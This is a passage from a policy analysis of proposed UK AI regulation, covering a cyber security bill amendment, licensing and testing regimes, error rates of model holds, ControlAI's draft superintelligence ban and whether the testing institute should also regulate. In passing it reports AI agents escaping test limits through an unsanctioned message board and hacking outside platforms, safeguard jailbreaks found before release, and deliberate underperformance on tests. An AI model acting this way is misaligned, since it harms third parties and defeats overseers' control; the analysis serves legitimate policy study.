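| Laboratory | The same, if a regulator has designated it as a critical supplier | Rely on the same powers if no regulator has designated it |
| Software firm | Little under the Bill as introduced, if it is small and does not supply the hospital directly | Stop it from selling the agent to other customers |
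| American developer | On Smith's reading of the amendment, inspection and tests of the model | Require a test before release, or delay or withdraw the model |

A minister could also consider a direction under Part 4. One night of failures at a single laboratory would probably not threaten national security. If the same agent failed in dozens of hospitals, the case for a direction would be much stronger. The minister could then tell the hospitals and laboratories to stop using the agent, but the model would stay on sale.

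Suppose that the Institute had discovered the fault a month before the developer released the model. No hospital would have been using it, there would have been no incident to report, and the developer would not yet have been anyone's supplier. The Institute could have warned the company, as it can today. Compulsory pre-release testing was meant to deal with this situation, and the amendment does not replace such testing. In November, after the government had tabled its clause, MPs on the Commons business committee still listed powers of access and powers to halt deployment among the gaps.

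### A week's notice

Parliament had very little time to examine any of this. UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, shows that the Commons committee finished in February 2026 after receiving nearly 40 written submissions, from organisations such as Microsoft, Cloudflare and National Grid. MPs completed the remaining Commons stages on 16 June, and the Lords held committee sittings at the start of September. The clause did not appear until 19 October, so none of those witnesses or committees could comment on it.

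Smith complained that the government had introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, and thought the Lords debate on Monday 26 October was likely to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. MPs did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). But at that stage MPs deal only with the changes the other House has made, usually in a short debate and without calling witnesses.

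The charge that ministers acted "quietly" is less convincing, because Narayan had announced the plan in a public speech a week earlier and the trade press had covered it. The haste is harder to defend, since the government was only exploring changes to the Bill on 12 October and had a clause ready for Parliament on 19 October.

Smith also warned about the effect on Britain's access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Regulation may have contributed to the European figure. The British figure is weaker evidence against this amendment, because Britain had no law on frontier models at the time. Companies may have been responding to other laws or putting a larger market first.

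Peers had already worried about how much the Bill left to ministers. The Lords committee that checks such powers reported on it in July, and in September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled an amendment in response. The amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have stopped the Secretary of State from using regulations to change what official reports on the cyber rules must cover. That power is small compared with a power to inspect and test AI companies. Another amendment in the same papers would have made those reports consider risks from suppliers outside the rules, which include most model developers.

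Ministers say the details will get proper attention later. The Cabinet Office promised to work them through with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. Regulations are easier to update than an Act, but Parliament cannot normally amend them. If ministers put the reporting rules and the inspection powers in one set of regulations, MPs who liked the rules but objected to the powers would have to accept or reject both.

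The government could have reduced this problem by putting limits in the Act itself. It could have said whether officials may act before an incident, required them to show that a test is necessary, and given developers a right of appeal. Ministers could then have updated the technical definitions without also setting the limits of their own powers.

### The Bill's status and the consultation

The Bill was still before Parliament on 28 November 2026, when Business Quarter described it as proposed legislation. Both Houses have to agree on the same text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent, the formal approval that makes it an Act. Ministers would then still have to make regulations before the powers that depend on them could take effect.

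The planned consultation with industry therefore matters more than usual. The government has left open how far duties to report and review AI incidents should extend beyond essential services to the companies that make AI models.

Getting companies to report near misses will be difficult. If an engineer stops the laboratory's agent just before it deletes the links, no patient is harmed and the company has a strong incentive not to report it. Yet a report would be as useful as one about a real failure, and it would arrive before anyone was hurt. Aviation deals with this partly by protecting people who report mistakes in confidence. If AI companies risked a fine each time they admitted a near miss, they would probably report few of them.

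Some in the industry want stronger powers than the government has described. Richard Wainwright of Okta, a digital identity company, asked ministers to consider including kill switches for AI agents in the Bill. A hospital could use one to cut off an agent's access within seconds, which would have limited the damage in the laboratory. Nobody would first have to judge whether the model should have been on the market.

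## What a regulator would require, decide and be able to stop

If the fault in the laboratory's agent came from the model it runs on, other businesses using that model could have it too. British regulators would deal with those businesses separately, each in its own sector. This is use-level regulation, which places legal duties on whoever uses an AI system. Model-level regulation places duties on the company that built the model, often before anyone else can use it. Hardly anyone wants model-level rules alone, so the debate is mostly about whether use-level rules are enough.

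### Model-level and use-level rules

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), Oli Ritchie urged Labour to keep its manifesto promise by creating a regulator for the largest models. It would start by enforcing the promises companies made at Seoul. Ritchie thinks this could reduce the overall burden of rules, because the government could ask a handful of developers to make their models resist jailbreaks, rather than asking thousands of businesses that build products on those models and have neither the expertise nor the access to comply. He compares this to road safety law, which sets rules for drivers and also requires carmakers to fit seat belts.

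Ritchie also argues that only developers can prevent some harms, such as a model starting sexual conversations with children, helping someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, or escaping human control. Sexual conversations are a weak example, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public can add its own filters and check users' ages. The biological weapon is a much better example, because the user is a criminal who will ignore any rule about use, and there may be no business between that person and the model for a sector regulator to inspect.

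The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, reached a similar view because of concerns about discrimination and privacy. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot a risk.

The government has kept to the approach of the 2023 white paper. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that, for the great majority of AI systems, regulation should apply where people put them to use. One advantage is that a health regulator can watch a system working with actual patients, while a model regulator has to anticipate its uses.

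Existing regulators could also start sooner. In a Lords debate that June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer wanted a short Act giving these regulators a duty to adopt common principles. The peer warned against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament still discussing the law in seven years.

Sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, are awkward for both sides. In a Commons exchange in May, published by Westminster Brief, a minister cited new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, replied that the Institute's pre-release work had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million such images. The new powers came too late for the people in those images, but a pre-release test of whether the model would help with weapons and cyber-attacks would probably have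 missed the problem too.

Use-level rules work best when a regulated organisation stands between the model and the harm. For the most serious dangers there often isn't one, which is the strongest reason for adding model-level rules. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that frontier models need new methods and institutions, but wants ministers to present a narrow safety bill as only a first step in governing AI.

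Ritchie expects voluntary testing to become less reliable as models become more dangerous. If the Institute warns a company about a new risk and the company releases the model anyway, someone harmed by the model could use the warning in a negligence claim. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody test its models for such risks.

### The committee's ten gaps

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed a report, *Guardrails for growth*, that set out what British law lacked. It had opened its inquiry four weeks earlier, on 13 October, by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs then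 questioned the Institute and government officials.

Using OECD productivity estimates, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust. This is plausible, but those estimates are not evidence that safety rules would make businesses adopt AI faster. The committee has more direct evidence of danger, including a warning from the head of MI5 that rogue actors are interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

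Several of the ten gaps concern the period before release. Britain has no official definition of acceptable harm, or of the level at which a risk becomes too high. It has no statutory power to access models and no independent verification of developers' safety claims. Developers do not have to produce safety evidence before releasing a model, and the state has too little control over how they train models, contain them and use them internally.

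Other gaps matter most once a model is in use. Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that a company cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters. The committee also found that people harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress and that whistleblowers need more protection.

Filling one gap without the others might achieve little. An inspector with full access to a model but no threshold to compare it with could describe a danger, but would have no rule for acting on it. Companies now set their own thresholds, but the committee concluded that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide how much risk is acceptable.

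The committee also thought that targeted rules would not be enough by themselves, and suggested combining them with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty could cover dangers that nobody had thought to list in an Act, but developers would find it hard to know in advance whether they had done enough. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how these laws would work together.

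### Coverage, thresholds and safety evidence

Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Alder on 1 June, under a law that fills most of these gaps. The developer first has to find out whether the law applies. A test based on computing power is the easiest to use early, because the developer knows before a training run begins roughly how many operations it will need. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

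Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can be more capable than other models trained with the same computing power, and developers keep finding ways to train models with less. If Alder took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the number needed to match it halved every year, a rival could build an equally capable model just over a year later and stay below the EU's threshold.

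A rule based on capability would target the danger directly, but nobody knows whether Alder has the capability until someone has tested it. A rule based on revenue would be simple to check and would spare universities and start-ups a lot of paperwork, but a start-up could build a dangerous model before it had earned anything. A sensible law would use computing power to decide who must run a screening test, and would also cover any other model that proved dangerous. It would use revenue only to set fees and reporting requirements.

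If the law covers Alder, the regulator needs to know how much danger is too much. Parliament might want to forbid any model that creates more than a tiny yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, but nobody can measure that chance for a particular model. The regulator would have to use things that testers can measure, such as how much better beginners plan laboratory work with Alder than with the internet alone, or how long an expert needs to break its safeguards. The Institute has measured both for other models. These measures are imperfect substitutes for the risk. For example, a rule that safeguards must withstand an expert for 20 hours gives little protection if the expert then publishes the jailbreak.

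The developer would then have to make a safety case for release, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, with evidence for each claim. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has recommended that American law require developers to prove that their systems are suitable for release. Developers would gain nothing from a short, weak test under this requirement, but taken literally it would block every release, since no test can prove that a dangerous ability is absent. The Act would need a lower standard, such as reasonable assurance, and the courts would have to decide what that meant.

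By this stage the developer's staff may have used Alder for months. In their November letter, the Institute's directors told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Prime Minister quoted the letter in an exchange published in Liam Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A model used in this way could cause damage, or help create a more dangerous successor, before the public had seen it. The regulator would therefore need some of its evidence before the developer used a model internally on a large scale and, for the largest projects, before the developer trained it.

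Someone independent also has to check the safety case. Burnham suggested that outside experts could do this from inside the laboratories. They would see far more than testers who send requests over the internet, but working beside a developer's staff would increase the risk of capture. Developers' control over what evaluators publish also weakens these checks. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but the law should require Alder's evaluator to send the regulator a complete report, even if parts of it are withheld from the public.

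### Licences, notifications and powers to intervene

The regulator now has to decide, and what happens if it hasn't done so by 1 June depends on the type of law. Under a notification scheme, the developer can release Alder once it has told the regulator about it. Under a licensing scheme, Alder stays off the market until the regulator gives permission. If the regulator has only a power to intervene, the developer needs no permission, but officials can order it to stop on grounds set out in the Act. Delay therefore harms the developer most under licensing, while the public bears more of the risk under the other two schemes.

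Britain already uses a mixture of these for company takeovers in sensitive industries. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government and wait for clearance, and ministers have 30 working days to approve the deal or begin a full assessment. An AI law could use a similar waiting period but let the developer go ahead if the regulator raised no objection in time. That would suit a new regulator with few staff, but a dangerous model could go on sale because the regulator hadn't finished reviewing it.

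*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung (then at OpenAI) and others, made an influential case for model-level rules. It argued that frontier models are hard to govern because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to keep officials informed, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences.

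Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, replied the same month that such controls would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build the best models.

Much of a licence's cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. If preparing an application cost £5 million, a developer with £10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with £20 million would spend 25%. The large company would also learn how the regulator assesses applications, which would help it with the next one.

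This objection is weaker at the top of the market, where few companies can afford the computing power anyway. It becomes stronger if the law uses a fixed threshold and cheaper training brings smaller firms above it each year. Ministers could reduce the problem by reviewing the threshold every year and paying for small developers' tests, but they could not eliminate it. A licensing authority decides who may compete, which gives established companies a strong incentive to lobby it.

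### How often a regulator would be wrong

Even with a fairly accurate test, the regulator would find it hard to decide which models to hold. Suppose that developers release 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous enough to justify a hold, and that the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the regulator held every flagged model, it would on average rightly hold 0.9 models a year and wrongly hold 1.9 (10% of the 19 safe models), so about two-thirds of its holds would be mistakes.

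The regulator could change the balance by moving the score at which it holds a model. The figures below are invented. Nobody knows the real error rates, because testers rarely find out which of the models they passed were dangerous.

| Setting | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Right holds a year | Wrong holds a year | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 2% | 0.7 | 0.38 | About 3 in 10 years |
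| Middle | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 in 10 years |
| Strict | 99% | 30% | 0.99 | 5.7 | 1 in 100 years |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one adds about eight wrong holds for each additional dangerous model caught, and moving from the middle to the strict setting adds about 42. If each hold lasted a month, those 42 holds would add up to three and a half years of delay to catch one more model. Most people would accept that if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but probably not if it made fraud slightly easier. A regulator should therefore set a different threshold for each kind of danger.

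Wrongly holding back a model also does more harm in some fields than in others. Some people argue that Britain needs the best models to defend itself against people who misuse them. Ritchie thinks this argument has some merit where defending is easier than attacking, but points out that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one. By that reasoning, delaying a safe model that finds and repairs software flaws could leave many organisations exposed. Delaying a model because of its skill in virology would usually do less harm.

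The results also depend on how rare dangerous models are. If only one release in 200 were dangerous, the same 90% test would produce about 22 wrong holds for every right one. In the original example, giving held models a second test with the same accuracy, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, would cut wrong holds from 1.9 to 0.19 a year, but it would also cut right holds from 0.9 to 0.81. The regulator would then miss about one dangerous model every five years instead of one every ten.

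A company whose model narrowly failed could also train it a little more and try again until it passed, so a test that caught 90% of dangerous models in its first year might catch fewer in its third.

### After the release

The regulator could approve a model's release with conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, wants a regulator that can compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). For example, the regulator might let the developer release Alder but restrict its strongest hacking functions to security firms whose identity the developer has checked. This condition would fail if the checks were careless or if a firm shared its account, so someone would have to audit compliance.

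The developer would also have to report incidents. Ministers knew about the summer's events partly because companies admitted them. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves reported some of the cases that Narayan described to Parliament, and a more secretive company might have said nothing. Under Burnham's principles, developers would report incidents rapidly, but he did not give a deadline or define an incident.

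A reporting duty that began at release would have missed one of the summer's most serious cases. In July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the case in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked him what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A useful law would cover testing and internal use, where a developer has the most control over what outsiders learn.

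The regulator could also struggle to handle the number of reports. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The regulator would need a short form for minor events and staff who could quickly pick out the serious ones.

In September the developer enables Alder to use other software and to work on a task for longer. The model's parameters have not changed, but it may now be able to do things that the June tests missed. The law would not cover this change if it required a full reassessment only after new training, but requiring one after every update would keep a company that made small changes each week under constant reassessment. The developer could instead run a short set of tests on every version and send Alder back to the regulator if a result changed by more than a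 set amount.

Suppose those tests show Alder giving dangerous help with a pathogen. In January 2026 an MP asked Narayan how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that the Institute judged to pose this kind of serious risk. Britain still has no power designed to do this. A good power to stop a model would also allow milder orders, such as switching off one function or barring new customers, because hospitals and businesses might already rely on Alder. The power would work best when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

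A regulator facing an urgent danger cannot wait for proof that would satisfy a court. Parliament could let it act on reasonable suspicion for a few weeks and require stronger evidence for any longer action. The regulator might still hesitate, since it would be blamed for an unnecessary shutdown and might get no credit for preventing an attack.

The developer also needs a way to appeal. The Act would have to say whether judges could reconsider the technical decision or only check that the regulator had followed the law. If an appeal automatically suspended the order, the developer could keep Alder on sale by filing one. If the order always stayed in force, a company could lose months of income because of a tester's mistake. Keeping the order in force but guaranteeing a hearing within two weeks would limit both problems. The judges would need technical advisers and a way to hear secret evidence.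 Two weeks is also a short time to find a fault in a complicated test.

### ControlAI's draft bill

The strictest proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a superintelligence ban put forward by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

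ControlAI's ban would begin well before anyone had built such a system. The draft lists four "precursor skills": carrying out cyber-attacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Even if that was not the aim, a developer whose work improved such a skill would be legally presumed to have created a substantial risk. To convict, a court would also have to find that the developer had failed to consider the risk properly or had unreasonably gone ahead.

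Models get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so most frontier training could trigger the presumption. The draft also bans substantially automating AI research, which leading developers are starting to do. An individual could go to prison for life for either offence. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of £10 billion could pay up to £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the model destroyed, unless investigators needed it as evidence. All this would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain.

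| Gap identified by the committee | What ControlAI's draft offers |
|---|---|
| Acceptable harms and risk thresholds | A ban on superintelligence, with four listed skills as warning signs |
| Access to models | Inspectors can demand access and technical help |
| Independent verification | Inspectors can run tests that the developer may not watch or record |
| Internal use, training and containment | Compulsory precautions in training, and a ban on automated AI research |
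| Safety evidence before release | No requirement to submit any |
| Incident reporting | Computing suppliers must report suspected offences, but developers have no general duty |
| Power to restrict or halt | Suspension notices and emergency directions |
| Irreversible release | No separate rule |
| Liability and redress | Prison and fines, but no compensation for victims |
| Whistleblowers | Anonymous reporting, conditional immunity and penalties for retaliation |

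The inspection powers are the best part of the draft, because inspectors could reuse a test whose contents the developer had never seen. A less drastic law could include the same powers.

Other parts need more work. The Act would take effect three months after Royal Assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to set up protections for people who report their own accidents. An engineer could therefore spend three months at risk of prosecution for reporting an unintended result. The clause on penalties for ignoring the training precautions also refers to the wrong subsection.

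The draft limits the Home Secretary's stop powers unevenly. The Home Secretary could give a developer an emergency direction if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of skill, even if the developer had broken no rule. Each direction could last up to six months, and renewing it would require a review and a statement to Parliament. A suspension notice would require a reasonable belief that someone had broken the law or was likely to, as well as a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. But it would have no maximum length, and the Home Secretary would not have to explain it to Parliament. The draft contains no right of appeal against either, so a developer would have to seek judicial review, where judges normally leave the technical judgement to the minister.

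## Whether the testing body should also be the regulator

In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that the Institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch. Some of these weaknesses could have let a user get instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic released the models anyway, and that the government should now give the Institute statutory powers.

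The finding alone does not prove that Anthropic was wrong. The Institute had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, so a rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would keep all of those systems off the market. Somebody has to decide how serious a weakness is and whether to allow the release anyway. That is a different job from finding the weakness, and people who want a regulator disagree about whether one organisation should do both.

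### Four designs

Apollo wanted the 2023 Taskforce to grow into a regulator by stages. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out a more direct route, in which the Institute would become an independent regulator under DSIT, which still existed at the time. Developers would need a training licence for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a computing licence and have to verify their customers' identities. Businesses building on a licensed model would need an application licence, granted automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

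This would be a lot of casework for a research institute. Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a data centre with about 100 of them would fall within the scheme. Running at full speed, those 100 chips would need more than three years to reach the training threshold. The Institute's staff would therefore spend time licensing sites that could not realistically train a frontier model. A higher limit for data centres would solve much of this problem.

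ControlAI would partly separate testing from decision-making within the new regulator. An AI Security Board, advised by a separate group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends making the AI Security Institute a statutory arm's-length body with no power to regulate. It would develop tests and standards but leave many of the assessments to outside evaluators. It would also monitor whether developers complied with any binding rules and publish its findings. Existing regulators would enforce those rules at first, perhaps followed by a new regulator. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties based on the AI Security Institute's evidence.

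Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been DSIT's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, co-wrote the paper. Policy staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to it, although they did not necessarily endorse every point. Developers have an interest in a testing body that cannot punish them, so the case for separating testing from regulation needs support from other sources.

Three months later, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) also recommended arm's-length status, in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. Their paper came from a meeting of experts held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. They argued that the Institute's influence came from its science and its cooperation with companies and other evaluators, and that arm's-length status would let it keep using that influence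 for the government's goals. They left open whether a new regulator or existing bodies should regulate developers, calling this "a key question for lawmakers". Two of them had also written the Tony Blair Institute paper, so the two recommendations are not fully independent.

Giving the testing body arm's-length status would leave open whether it should also be the regulator, because some arm's-length bodies regulate and others don't. Ofcom is at arm's length from ministers and can fine companies. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards and which the Tony Blair Institute offers as a model, is also at arm's length but has no power to fine companies.

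The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee leans towards having the Institute supply technical evidence and a new regulator act on it. In its November 2026 report, the committee credits voluntary cooperation for much of the Institute's success and wants the government to protect that cooperation. But it found that cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ", and it wants new statutory powers to fill such gaps.

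The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a much broader regulator. This would be a single independent body, set up by statute, that would take up concerns from the public, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Its work would range from face recognition in public places to software that flags workers for disciplinary action. It would need many lawyers and discrimination experts, and would probably still rely on the Institute to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

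The government's present approach is the least ambitious of the four designs. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told the Lords in January 2026 that existing regulators will act, informed by the AI Security Institute's findings. This needs little new law. The Tony Blair Institute suggests strengthening the approach by letting sector regulators share the AI Security Institute's tools, staff and access to models, so that each need not build its own laboratory.

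But better tools would not give those regulators power over releases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, confirmed in August 2026 that it was monitoring incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked outside parties during testing, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* The ICO can act if a company mishandles personal data, but it cannot block a model's release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says no existing regulator can test an AI system before release or prevent its release. Some central government activities have no sector regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in comments reported by Computer Weekly.

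Ministers have not ruled out going further. Narayan said in August that he would consider compulsory testing if existing mechanisms failed, UC Today reported. Within weeks, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the Institute. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne that the government was still examining how "existing institutions" needed to respond.

### Whether developers would stop talking

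The main argument for two bodies is that developers speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. Today, an engineer who tells the Institute about a half-fixed weakness gets help fixing it. If the same testers could delay the launch, the company's lawyers would want to read every message first. The loss of openness could be considerable, since ministers say the Institute's findings have led to changes in models before release.

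Yet developers have withheld models from the Institute even though it had no power to punish them. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was already "concerned" in 2024 by suggestions that the Institute could not get unreleased models, and the interruption of September 2026 had nothing to do with fear of British penalties. Having no power to punish developers does not guarantee the Institute access, but it may make conversations more useful once a developer has granted it.

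Aviation separates investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) can demand evidence after a crash, but it cannot fine or prosecute anyone, and its legal purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) licenses pilots and airlines and enforces the rules.

The courts have protected this arrangement. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people. Police asked the High Court for the statements the pilot had given to the AAIB. The court released film from the cockpit but withheld the statements, because releasing them could discourage people from speaking frankly to investigators. The police could still use other evidence and interview witnesses themselves.

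The AAIB therefore has compulsory powers and still gets candid evidence. An AI law could copy this by giving the Institute a right to test models while limiting how a regulator could use what engineers told the Institute in confidence. The regulator would have its own right to demand the developer's records, so a company could not keep a fact from the regulator by telling the Institute first.

The comparison is weaker before a model's release, when the Institute might discover a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. It would need an exception that let it warn the regulator at once. The AAIB similarly publishes urgent safety warnings before an investigation ends. But developers would know about the exception, and might become most guarded about the most serious weaknesses.

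Cyber security is a closer match, because companies there report weaknesses that attackers could still exploit. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helps organisations that have suffered an attack. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine the same organisations if they failed to protect personal data. In 2023 the two bodies agreed that the Centre would not pass an organisation's confidential information to the ICO without its consent. The ICO also agreed to look for ways to reward organisations that worked with the Centre.

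One case suggests that cooperation can lower a fine. Advanced, a software company that supplies the NHS, suffered a ransomware attack in 2022. The ICO first proposed a fine of £6.09 million but in 2025 settled on £3.07 million, partly because Advanced had cooperated with the Centre, the National Crime Agency and the NHS. The reduction had other causes too, so it is unclear how much of it was due to cooperation.

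Separating the Centre from the regulator has not stopped victims from hiding attacks. In 2023 the Centre and the ICO jointly complained that many victims still kept ransomware attacks secret. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make the organisations it covers report serious incidents to both their regulator and the Centre, so ministers evidently do not think voluntary reports to the Centre are enough.

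The Tony Blair Institute's design would lose some of the candour it is meant to protect, because the AI Security Institute would publish developers' failures to comply, share information with regulators, and supply the evidence for ministers' penalties. A company facing a penalty may not care much that ministers, rather than the testers, impose it. To get the benefit of separating the two roles, Parliament would have to specify which information the testers could pass on, as the Centre and the ICO did.

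### The case for one body

The nuclear industry shows that companies can be open with a regulator that has great power over them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation writes the principles by which its inspectors judge safety, examines new reactor designs, licenses sites and can prosecute operators. Before a company chooses a site, it can ask for a Generic Design Assessment, in which specialists examine the design in increasing detail at the company's expense. The assessment is voluntary, but a company whose design fails it has little chance of getting a site licence.

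The French companies EDF and Areva submitted their EPR reactor design to British regulators in 2007. In 2009 British, French and Finnish inspectors objected that the computer system that ran the reactor and the one that kept it safe were too closely connected, so one fault might disable both. The companies added a backup that used no software, and the British regulators accepted the design in December 2012. EDF is now building the reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

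In that case the people who understood the technical fault could also insist on a remedy, without having to explain the finding to a second organisation or persuade it to act. The inspectors' power made the companies more forthcoming, and the companies disclosed a detailed design because they needed approval.

An AI regulator could not simply copy this. Assessing the EPR took more than five years, while developers now replace their leading models within months. EDF also had to build in Britain to sell British nuclear power, which gave inspectors far more leverage than an AI regulator would have over software that a company can launch elsewhere first.

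The shortage of skilled people strengthens the case for having one body do both jobs. If a new regulator hired 30 specialists and took half of them from the Institute, the Institute would lose about one in seven of its technical staff. The regulator could borrow the Institute's staff instead, but it would have to trust judgements it could not check.

Decisions also tend to take longer with two bodies. Nuclear companies, for example, deal with the Office for Nuclear Regulation, environmental regulators and planning authorities. In November 2025 a review for the government led by the economist John Fingleton found this system too complicated and slow, and proposed a single commission to take the final decisions. Decisions about AI would need to be faster. When the Institute received the later version of Mythos Preview, its testers could see straight away that their published results were out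 of date. A separate regulator would have needed a new report, time to question it and perhaps a hearing before it could change a condition.

Setting up a separate regulator would also take time. The Tony Blair Institute estimated in 2024 that a new regulatory function would need several years. The testing body already exists, so it could start using any powers an Act gave it as soon as they took effect, although it would still have to hire lawyers and investigators.

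### How enforcement could change the research

A regulator needs tests that it can defend in court, but researchers often learn more from other tests. If a scientist at a combined body had six weeks before a model's launch, she could repeat an established cyber test until the result was reliable, or try a new way of detecting when a model deliberately underperforms. The deadline would push her towards the cyber test. After a few years, the body might have excellent evidence about familiar dangers but know much less about new ones.

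Managers could limit the damage by giving research its own budget and staff. But unless the law protected these, managers would probably move the researchers onto regulatory cases in the first emergency.

Enforcement could also make testers less willing to admit mistakes, since an admission might help a developer win its appeal. In a combined body, this pressure would be strongest when the body's own error had caused the decision under appeal.

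A testing body that is separate from the regulator can examine the regulator's work. After the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) looked beyond the pilot and found that those planning, running and overseeing the display had no formal systems for managing its dangers. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) was responsible for overseeing air displays, so if the AAIB had been part of the CAA, its investigators would have been criticising their own employer.

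This benefit depends on the regulator having some technical staff. If it relied on the Institute for all its knowledge, it would usually approve whatever the Institute recommended, and separating the two would add little scrutiny. A dozen people who could repeat a test and challenge its results might be enough to prevent this. ControlAI's separate board would provide less scrutiny, because its members would share a budget and a reputation with the people who ran the tests.

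### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the nearest existing example of a combined frontier tester and regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and it does so through the office. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can request API access or deeper access, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

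Developers do not need permission from the EU's AI Office to release a model. Those that have signed the EU code of practice promise to send the office a report on a high-risk model's dangers and safeguards by the time of release. The Commission can discuss a problem with a developer before using its strongest powers, and can make the developer's promises binding. This gives developers a reason to talk to the Commission early, even though it can punish them.

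OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the leading American developers agreed to share safety information with a body that would soon be able to fine them, which counts against the strongest version of the candour argument. But they also had a market of about 450 million people to consider, and signing gave them a simpler way to show they were obeying the law.

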